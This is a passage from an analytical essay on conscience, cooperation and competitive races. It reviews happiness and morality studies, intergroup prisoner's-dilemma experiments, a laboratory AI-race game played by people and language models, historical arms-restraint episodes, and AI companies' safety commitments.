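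### Whether good people are happier

A conscience takes years to form, so researchers can learn little from a short experiment about what it is like to live with one. They have to compare people as they are. They cannot rely on people's own accounts of their morals, because someone who likes to give a good impression will probably claim to be both good and happy.

Jessie Sun, Wen Wu and Geoffrey Goodwin therefore relied on other people's judgments of how moral someone was in *Are Moral People Happier?* (2025). Close friends and relatives rated American students, and colleagues rated Chinese employees. In a third study, Americans nominated the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew. Among about 1,500 people, those whom others considered more moral generally reported being happier and finding more meaning in life. This was as true of integrity as of kindness, so it bears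 on Ana's case more directly than the experiments with gifts do. The link generally remained when the researchers allowed for how much the raters liked the person.

These results do not show that being good makes people happy, because happiness may also make people behave better, as *The Relations Among Prosocial Behavior, Life Satisfaction, and Hedonic Balance* notes. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes the relationship between altruism and well-being as running in both directions. A third factor, such as money, could also produce both. Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025) found in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* that financially better-off people in 76 countries were more inclined to help others.

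Income seems to explain only part of why people who give to charity report higher well-being. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, a study of more than 15,000 people, those who had given to charity in the past month reported well-being about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Adjusting for age, gender and income reduced the difference by only about a sixth. Health, temperament and friendships could still account for the rest.

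*Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* measured character first and well-being later in 1,209 American workers. It found that those who lived by high moral standards had 21% to 51% lower odds of depression, depending on the measure. The order of measurement makes it less likely that depression came first, but someone who is becoming depressed may already judge their own character harshly.

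Another problem with using these findings to answer Hume's sensible knave is that people with a good reputation may be happier because others trust and help them. The knave has a good reputation too, so Sun, Wu and Goodwin's raters would probably have counted him as moral. Cooperating with Ben in private does nothing for Ana's reputation, so it would not bring her this benefit.

### Comparing the feeling with the loss

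In the 2008 experiment, people who received $20 were no happier that evening than people who received $5. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but most of us would not expect $15 to change someone's day much. If that is right, Ana will hardly notice the $4, and even a faint satisfaction could make up for it.

Larger losses can outweigh the satisfaction of cooperating because they last longer. Suppose cooperating makes someone 0.3 standard deviations happier for one day, and losing the money makes her 0.01 standard deviations less happy each day she misses it. The satisfaction offsets 30 days of the loss. Few people would miss $4 for that long. But someone who lost a promotion because she refused to falsify a report might be slightly poorer for 20 years, or about 7,300 days. At the same daily rate, she would lose over 200 times as much happiness as she gained on the first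 day.

She could still be better off if she would otherwise have felt guilty for years. Hume's claim about peace of mind is most plausible for serious wrongs like this, but experimenters cannot test it by getting people to commit them. Our best evidence is therefore about small sacrifices, where a mistake about the effect on happiness matters least.

If giving made people happier however much they gave, we might also expect them to give more. Kim and colleagues discuss a reviewer's question about why people who can divide money with a stranger typically give only 20% to 25%. Perhaps people do not foresee how happy giving will make them. When Dunn, Aknin and Norton described their experiment to 109 other students, 69 thought they would be happier spending the money on themselves. But the Berkeley students predicted fairly accurately how happy they would be. Or perhaps a small gift provides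 most of the good feeling, and a larger one adds little. In that case, cooperating could make Ana happier if it cost her $4 but less happy if it cost her $400.

### What it means to be better off

These studies measure how people feel and what they think of their lives. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and suffering make a life better or worse for the person living it. If it is true, feelings are all we need to measure, and a good feeling based on a mistake counts as much as any other. On this view, if Ana feels nothing after cooperating, she is worse off by whatever enjoyment the $4 would have bought.

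A second theory is that people are better off when they get what they want. If every want counts, the woman who returned the $300 benefited from doing so. But then nobody could knowingly choose what is worse for them, as Sen thought committed people do. Defenders of the theory often reply that only wants about one's own life count. In that case, fulfilling Ana's wish for Ben to have more money doesn't make her better off, but fulfilling her wish to be an honest person might. If it does, she gains something by cooperating even if she never thinks about it again, while the knave would gain nothing because he has no such wish.

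On a third view, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and integrity may be one of them. *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* traces a similar idea to Aristotle, who held that to live virtuously is to live happily. His word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, is closer to "flourishing" than to "feeling good". Ou-Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish hedonic from eudaimonic well-being. Psychologists often measure eudaimonic well-being by asking people how meaningful their lives seem. The answers cannot settle whether honesty is good for someone who sees no point in it, because they only record how people see their own lives.

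The best argument for this third view is that we seem to care about more than how our lives feel. Two people might be equally content and both believe they have never betrayed a friend, though one of them has forgotten several betrayals. Many people would prefer to have the life of the one whose belief is true, and not only for the sake of the friends.

A hedonist can answer that this confuses being a better person with having a better life. We admire someone who goes to prison rather than inform on her friends partly because she gave up so much. If her integrity fully made up for the years in prison, it would be hard to see what she had sacrificed. Integrity could still be part of a good life but be worth less to her than her freedom. So anyone who says Ana is better off for cooperating, although she feels no better, needs a reason to think this one honest act adds more to her life than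 $4 would.

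## Choosing for a group: experiments on rivalry and races

When Ana cooperates with Ben, she bears the loss herself. But most races are between states or firms, and whoever decides for one bears only a small part of its loss.

Suppose Ana leads a team of 100 people and Ben leads another. Each team member, including the leader, gets the payment in the original table. If Ben cooperates, Ana's cooperation costs her team $400. Her own share of the loss is $4, and she gets a satisfaction worth 5, so she is better off. The other 99 people lose $396 and may get nothing in return.

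### Spending other people's money

A leader is a kind of trustee who looks after other people's money or security, and her clear conscience does not obviously justify sacrificing either. We would think badly of a pension manager who turned down good investments because refusing them made her feel noble. Williams's charge of moral self-indulgence was fairly weak against Ana, who bore the loss herself, but it fits this manager much better.

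The trustee objection seems right about moral satisfaction, because a leader's satisfaction does not grow with the number of people who pay for it. If Ana had 50 million people on her side, she would be spending $200 million on a feeling worth $5. Some other reasons for cooperating do grow with the number of people, such as concern for the other team. If Ben cooperates, Ana's cooperation brings his team $500 and costs hers $400. The ratio is the same for two countries as for two people, so she has a reason to cooperate in either case if she values a dollar for Ben's team more than 80 cents for her own.

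But a trustee may not be free to value the other side's money so highly. People hire a lawyer to put their interests first, and Ana's team could reasonably tell her to be generous with her own money instead. The team's claim on her has limits, however, just as a lawyer may not bribe a judge to help a client.

One reply to the trustee objection is that the people Ana represents have moral interests too. They may not want to profit from cheating Ben's team, and they may feel guilty about what she does in their name. If all 100 of them would get satisfaction worth $5 each from belonging to a team that cooperated, the total would be $500, more than the $400 they lose. If only some of them would, the total exceeds the loss only when they make up more than 80% of the team, and the rest would still lose $4 each and get no satisfaction in return. Ana also has to know how her team feels, and she could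 easily assume that everyone shares her conscience.

Another version of the reply doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. If it would be wrong for each member of the team to exploit Ben, appointing Ana to do it for them doesn't make it right. This argument is good when defecting would break a promise or otherwise wrong Ben's team, but much weaker when cooperating would only be generous, because a team has no duty to let its leader give its money away.

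### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction "does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord", while someone who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Weber did not think that people of conviction were necessarily irresponsible, or that responsible people were necessarily opportunists.

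Suppose Ana is sure that Ben will defect, but she cooperates out of conviction and her team loses $100. She can say that Ben is to blame for his own choice. Under an ethic of responsibility, however, she has to answer for the loss because she foresaw it. She may also have to answer for what Ben's team does with the extra $800 it gets, which could matter far more than the $100 in a contest over weapons.

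Cooperating can be the responsible choice for a leader. In the assurance game, where a lone defector gets only $4, Ana's team can expect to earn more from cooperation if the chance that Ben will cooperate is above one in three. If she thinks the chance is one in two but defects to be safe, she has made a worse choice for her own people. A leader who helps to start a dangerous race is also responsible for that.

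Weber also did not think a politician should only calculate. He admired a person who feels responsible for the consequences and still reaches a point where they say, like Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." But his view does not fully answer the trustee objection, because other people may have to live with the results of the leader's stand.

### Why groups compete more than individuals

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups were generally more competitive.

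Wildschut and colleagues start from the theory that groups feel more greed and more fear than individuals. In Ana's game, greed would be the wish to get $10 instead of $6, and fear would be the worry about getting $1 instead of $2. The difference between groups and individuals was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when the players could talk freely, and when a group decided together instead of letting each member decide. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent copy whatever the players did. This fits the theory, because players can't exploit such an opponent for long and have little to fear from it if they cooperate.

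The way groups reach decisions may explain part of the difference. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes an experiment by Morgan and Tindale in which three people first chose privately and then agreed on a group decision. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two had wanted to cooperate.

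Suppose that 60% of people want to cooperate and that groups of three form at random. If every group followed its majority, about 65% of groups would cooperate. At the rates Morgan and Tindale found, and assuming that unanimous groups always do what their members want, only about 45% would. Most groups would compete after discussion, even though most people wanted to cooperate before it.

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart tested whether people also compete because they think they owe it to their group. They had female students at the University of Southampton play a prisoner's dilemma once, after talking with their opponent by video for a minute. Some played for themselves. Others believed they would share their earnings equally with two teammates. Half the players in each condition expected to meet the people on their side of the room afterwards and discuss what they had done, while the others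 expected their choices to stay anonymous. The table shows how often they defected.

| | Anonymous choice | Expected to discuss the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Playing for themselves** | 17% | 14% |
| **Playing for a group** | 26% | 50% |

Sharing money with teammates made no significant difference by itself. Players competed much more only when they also expected to face those teammates. The evidence that this expectation affected group members more than individuals is not very strong, and in one alternative analysis it fell just short of statistical significance. But earlier experiments had also found that people compete more when they are accountable to their own group.

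The students also said which choice they thought their teammates wanted. About half of the group members thought their teammates wanted them to defect, whether or not they expected a discussion with them. But this belief clearly predicted defection only among those who expected a discussion. If group members had felt a duty to do what their teammates wanted, we might expect the belief to have predicted defection in private too. They seem to have been more worried about their teammates' disapproval than about their own consciences.

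The players may also have greatly overestimated how much their teammates wanted them to compete. When group members chose anonymously, only 26% defected, although the money was for the whole team. This assumes that the anonymous choices show what people wanted for their teams.

This creates a problem for the trustee objection, which suggests that leaders should answer to the people whose money they spend. Leaders who expect to do so may compete more than those people would like. Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, found that leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than individuals. Guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to anyone competed about as much as individuals did. A conscience thus seems to affect a leader's choices more when nobody supervises her. Few of us would want to abolish supervision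 for that reason, since the next leader may not be prone to guilt. It would be better for leaders to find out what their people want than to assume that those people want to win.

### When loyalty feels like the right thing to do

Conscience can also give a leader a reason to defect. Cohen, Montoya and Insko (2006), in *Group Morality and Intergroup Relations*, argue that people often praise hostility towards outsiders and consider it morally right, even when they would condemn the same behaviour between two individuals.

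Suppose Ana gets a satisfaction worth 5 from being fair to Ben if she cooperates, and one worth *L* from being loyal to her team if she defects. Judged by her own payoffs, she should cooperate only if 5 − *L* is more than 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is again the chance that Ben cooperates. If she is sure that he will, she should defect whenever *L* is more than 1. She would then have more money, a clear conscience and her team's gratitude, but Ben's team would be poorer.

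People can be loyal to their group without wanting to hurt the other side, but the two motives are hard to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ana can earn more for her team only by taking money from Ben's. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate”*, designed a game that separates them. Each member of two groups receives some money and can keep it or contribute to either of two pools. Both pools help the member's own group, but the second also harms the other group.

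Suppose two teams have three members each. A contribution to either pool costs the contributor $2 and pays $1 to every member of her team, including her, so the team gains $1 overall. A contribution to the second pool also takes $1 from each of the three rivals. If all six people contribute once to the first pool, each ends up $1 better off. If they all contribute to the second pool instead, the gains and losses from the pools cancel out, and each ends up $2 worse off.

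In the experiment, people contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When team members could talk before playing, they contributed more to it but did not become more willing to harm the other group. Halevy and colleagues compared this with an older version of the game that has only the harmful pool, where a contributor who seems hostile may just be helping her team in the only way available. Offering the harmless pool also reduced conflict when groups played each other repeatedly.

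Other evidence is less encouraging. Research described on Naked Capitalism (2019) used a game in which players can pay to destroy an opponent's money without gaining anything themselves. Groups did this more often than individuals, even after the opponent had been kind to them. Neither fear of the opponent nor a wish to get even can easily explain this. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (2023) notes that people in real groups based on shared moral beliefs also seem willing to harm outsiders, but adds that such groups often have a history of conflict, which may be the real cause.

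These experiments suggest that duty to one's own side is most likely to intensify a contest when the act that helps that side also harms the other. A government that wants to protect its citizens can build shelters or missiles, and only the missiles threaten anyone else. If missiles are its only option, its rival cannot tell loyalty from hostility and may respond the same way to both. A race for a prize that only one side can win has no equivalent of the harmless pool, because every step forward helps one's own side and hurts the other.

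### A laboratory race to develop AI

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 each.

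At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced half the maximum risk. The loser kept their points from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

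If both players always choose Safe, each can expect 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, the rounds bring 18 and the prize 50, so each can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected score only if the maximum risk is above about 13%. The table shows a player's expected score in each case, assuming each player sticks to one choice throughout.

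| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It is a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 51%, and an assurance game between about 51% and 92%. Both of the higher risks in the experiment fall in the assurance game range, so players who stuck to one choice needed only enough trust in their rival to choose Safe there, not a conscience.

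How much a player needs to trust the rival depends heavily on the maximum risk. When that risk is 60%, always choosing Safe pays better than always choosing Unsafe only if the chance that the rival is Safe is above about 68%. When it is 90%, a chance of 3% is enough.

Real players could also change their choices during the race, which again gives them a reason to defect. Suppose Ben always chooses Safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%. If Ana chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds, she wins by half a step. She then has 110.4 points and a 10% chance of losing them, so she expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if she had always chosen Safe. Two players who always choose Safe are therefore not in equilibrium at any of the three levels of risk. A player who wants to protect a safe outcome has to be ready to respond when the other chooses Unsafe.

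When the risk is highest and Ben always chooses Unsafe, Ana's best response is to choose Safe in the first round and copy him from then on. She stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps about 16.6 points without any risk. If she chose Unsafe from the start, she would tie with him and could expect only 6.8. Losing can be better in this game because only the winner suffers the setback. Outside the game, an accident at a rival's laboratory may also harm the company or country that is behind.

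### What the players responded to

The main analysis covers 338 people and leaves out the first round. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference.

This is surprising, since someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won would have faced a 45% chance of losing everything at the highest risk level, 90%. People who had worked out the expected payoffs should have been much more cautious at 90% than at 60%, so many probably did not work them out.

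The higher rate of Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 10% is also hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version later, and South Africans made up 69% of its players but only 23% of those who played with a maximum risk of 60%. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the three levels of risk were no longer significant.

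Attitudes to risk did not predict players' choices much either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe was the rival's last move. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

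Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being behind did not clearly make them more reckless. The findings about the rival's last move and race position were also exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original predictions had failed. Together, all the factors they considered explained only a small part of what people did.

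Someone who copies a rival's Unsafe choice might be afraid of losing the prize, be angry, or think that a rival who takes risks no longer deserves her restraint. The same analysis could not show that the rival's choice caused hers, since each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race. But if players do respond to each other in this way, one Unsafe choice can start a series of them, even between two people who would have been happy to stay Safe.

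The experiment did not test whether people would hold back for the sake of outsiders. An Unsafe choice could cost the rival the prize, but a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players could have chosen Safe just to protect themselves. Players also kept their own winnings, so none was a trustee. To test concern for outsiders, an experimenter could promise a donation to a hospital and cancel it if either player had a setback. To test the trustee objection as well, the experimenter could have some players race for their own money and others for a team's. If a leader's conscience matters, the possible loss to the hospital should make some players slow down even when that lowers their own expected winnings.

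### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the race to language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven models played against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

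The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives rates of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
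| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is much closer to the choices that maximize expected payoff than anything people did. GPT-5-nano's caution is harder to defend as a way to earn points, since it was just as cautious when the maximum risk was only 10%.

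A model can match the human average without playing like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the weight in these predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was almost the same as theirs. Claude Sonnet 5's figure was the closest to people's, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe much less often.

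People also differed from each other far more than the copies of any one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The average of 56% among people therefore combines many cautious players with many reckless ones. If one company's model made decisions for many competitors, this variety could disappear, and whether the race was safe might depend on which model they used.

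The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models at six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured willingness to take risks had made almost no difference. The models were following a description that someone else had written, so these changes are weak evidence of any stable preference of their own. A trustee who used such a model would therefore still be responsible, because much would depend on how she described the job.

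We also don't know how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Larger models may do much better. But if a model chooses Safe because the word sounds good, or Unsafe because it has lost track of the score, its choice doesn't show how it weighs risk against winning.

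## Restraint in actual arms and AI races

In the laboratory race, each player could see the payoff of every choice. Governments and companies in a real race have to estimate what winning or losing would be worth and guess what their rivals want. If they guess wrong, two sides that would both prefer to stop may keep racing.

### Which game the superpowers were playing

Many strategists described the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, as did the psychologist Morton Deutsch of the race for the hydrogen bomb. American leaders believed the Soviet Union would have tested the bomb and tried to profit from its lead if it had developed the bomb first. Deutsch thought they were probably right. The United States went ahead, the Soviet Union tried to catch up, and soon both had stockpiles. Each side was tempted to get ahead and afraid of falling behind, and acting on these motives made both less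 secure.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union each preferred to arm regardless of what the other did. He surveyed US senators and people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and studied both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the superpowers were in what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side liked mutual disarmament best but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one with nuclear weapons.

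Suppose Ana and Ben both have the preferences of the assurance game, in which a lone defector gets $4, but each thinks the other would get $10 by defecting alone. Ana expects Ben to defect, so she defects too and gets $2 instead of $1. Ben reasons the same way. Each then sees the other defect, which seems to confirm what they feared.

A stronger conscience could solve this problem, but at an unnecessary cost. If Ana thinks there is one chance in ten that Ben will cooperate, cooperating costs her 70 cents on average, so moral satisfaction worth more than that would be enough to make cooperating worthwhile. But she would still expect to end up with $1 nine times out of ten. If she learned what Ben really wants, and came to think there was more than a one-in-three chance that he would cooperate, she would need no moral satisfaction.

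Ana's word would not convince Ben that she wants the same thing, since an exploiter would say so too. But she could make a sacrifice first, as a country does when it dismantles some of its weapons. This would reassure Ben only if an exploiter would be much less willing to do it than a sincere person. Suppose Ben thinks there is a one in five chance that she is sincere. If 80% of sincere people would make the sacrifice and only 10% of exploiters would, he should raise his estimate to two in three. But if 60% of exploiters would make it too, because they would lose little or gain good publicity, he should raise it only to one in four, which is still too low for him to cooperate.

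Plous's evidence is suggestive, but not strong. Senators had reason to describe their own country as peaceful, and the people standing in for Soviet leaders may not have thought as those leaders did. A later survey of Australian parliamentarians, business people, and army and peace groups found that more respondents saw the superpowers as in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual dilemma. But the Australians were judging from outside, so their answers don't show what either superpower wanted.

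### What makes an AI race easier to stop

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this kind of analysis to AI companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a company cooperates if it invests an acceptable amount in making its systems safe, secure and beneficial, even if it competes on everything else.

Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Let *a* be what it gets if both cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only it defects, and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate if

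*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this formula. Companies have more reason to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*), lose less when a rival exploits them (a higher *b*), gain less from exploiting a rival (a lower *c*), or suffer more if everyone defects (a lower *d*).

In Ana's original game, where these four payoffs are $6, $1, $10 and $2, she earns more by defecting however likely Ben is to cooperate. With a fine that cut the lone defector's payoff to $5, Ana should cooperate if she thinks Ben is more than 50% likely to. If insurance also raised the lone cooperator's payoff to $1.50, a chance above one in three would be enough. Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma because any change that solves the dilemma would also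 solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa.

The fifth factor has mixed effects. If a race between two careless companies would end in disaster, *d* might fall to zero. With the other payoffs unchanged, Ana would then be playing chicken, and she would want to defect if she trusted Ben to cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that trust encourages defection in some games. A company that holds back may also suffer from a disaster that its rival causes. In that case *b* falls along with *d*, and the danger gives the company much less reason to hold back alone.

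Askell and colleagues expect a race to the bottom on safety to be worse when the leading companies are closely matched, when winning is worth much more than losing, and when some companies underestimate the risks. Other industries usually avoid such a race because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily tell how safe a system is, many of the people it could harm are not customers, and the damage might be more than a company could pay for.

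Repeated dealings should help, unless progress is so fast that one company could gain a decisive lead, which would make the race more like a one-shot game. Askell and colleagues also warn that being first may not be a large advantage, because later entrants can learn from earlier ones. They were analysing a fairly pessimistic case and did not predict it.

### Nixon and biological weapons

Leaders have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for their rivals to agree. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He warned that such weapons could start global epidemics and harm future generations.

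Nixon also had strategic reasons. His officials had concluded that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage interest in them. Nixon gave up a stockpile and the means to produce more, and many researchers had to find other work, but the United States lost little military power.

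The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty came into force in 1975 and banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

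Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work better. So the most complete of the three acts of restraint discussed here did not reassure the Soviet Union, partly because its officials could not verify it.

This does not show that Nixon made a mistake. If his officials were right, the United States was better off without these weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so giving them up was close to a dominant action. A small moral satisfaction would have been enough to make up for the material loss, and he may not have needed any. His decision also made the treaty easier to agree, and the treaty may have discouraged other countries from acquiring such weapons even though the Soviet Union broke it.

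### Gorbachev and nuclear tests

In July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join the moratorium, and extended it several times when the United States did not. He presented the moratorium as a step towards a world without nuclear weapons.

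He also had strategic reasons to want a test ban. It would have hindered American work on new weapons, including some missile defence designs, and helped him limit military spending. Even if the Americans refused, he could win support in Western Europe by appearing more peaceful than them.

The moratorium lasted about 18 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Soviet weapons designers lost time, but the Soviet Union kept its weapons and could resume testing at any time. Ronald Reagan's officials called the offer propaganda. They argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not be sure of detecting violations. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

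The American officials had reason to doubt the moratorium as evidence, because a Soviet leader who wanted superiority might well have stopped testing for a while to embarrass his rival. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This was more convincing, because a government that planned to cheat would have had much more to lose by letting them in. The two governments began new talks on testing in late 1987 and measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment in 1988. Gorbachev was changing so much else by then that it is hard to know how much the moratorium contributed.

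### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Tactical weapons are designed for use in battle rather than against distant cities or missile bases. Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and Gorbachev did so eight days later. Between them, the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

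Bush spoke of a chance to make the world less dangerous, but he was also giving up weapons that had lost most of their purpose. The United States had kept many of them in Europe to stop an invasion by the Soviet Union and its allies, but that alliance had dissolved that summer. If American forces had used them, many would have exploded in friendly countries. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials also worried that Soviet weapons might fall into the wrong hands as the country broke up. A public American offer gave Gorbachev a good reason to bring those weapons back under central control.

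This therefore closely resembled the situation Plous described, except that both sides now had good reason to believe the other wanted the same thing. Bush did not have to sacrifice much, and Gorbachev answered quickly because the withdrawals served his interests too. The lack of inspections caused problems later, as American officials came to doubt that Russia had kept all its promises.

Rivals don't always respond this way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, disputes the view that other countries hold back when the United States does. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut. Three cases are too few to show how often restraint works, but in these three the rival's response seems to have depended more on what it wanted and could verify than on how much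 the first country gave up. None of the three leaders gave up something that he clearly thought his country needed, so they are poor examples of people accepting a large loss for a clear conscience.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

An AI company that slows down alone could lose much more than Bush did if its rivals use the time to overtake it. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards, but it removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take "regardless of what others do" from those it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026).

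Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead.

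Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for a way that companies and governments could slow down or pause together. Anthropic also argued that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is a claim about consequences, so pointing out that stopping would give Anthropic's staff a clearer conscience doesn't answer it.

Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building the most powerful AI first. The risk of disaster is 5% if it wins and 15% if a rival wins, so the overall risk is 11%. If the company drops out, a rival will win and the risk rises to 15%. But suppose the rivals would take more time without the company close behind them, which would cut their risk to 10%. Dropping out would then reduce the overall risk from 11% to 10%. The argument for staying in the race therefore depends on the company being more careful than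 its rivals and on its progress not making them much more reckless.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the second point. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. He replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety practices are still far from good enough.

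Even if Anthropic is right that stopping alone would do harm, it may still have reason to promise to stop if others do. In an assurance game, that promise is much more useful than a promise to stop whatever others do, as long as the others can check that it is being kept. An unconditional promise gives a rival who wants to win no reason to stop.

### A petition and two pauses

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to SmarterX, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both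 companies officially backed the statement.

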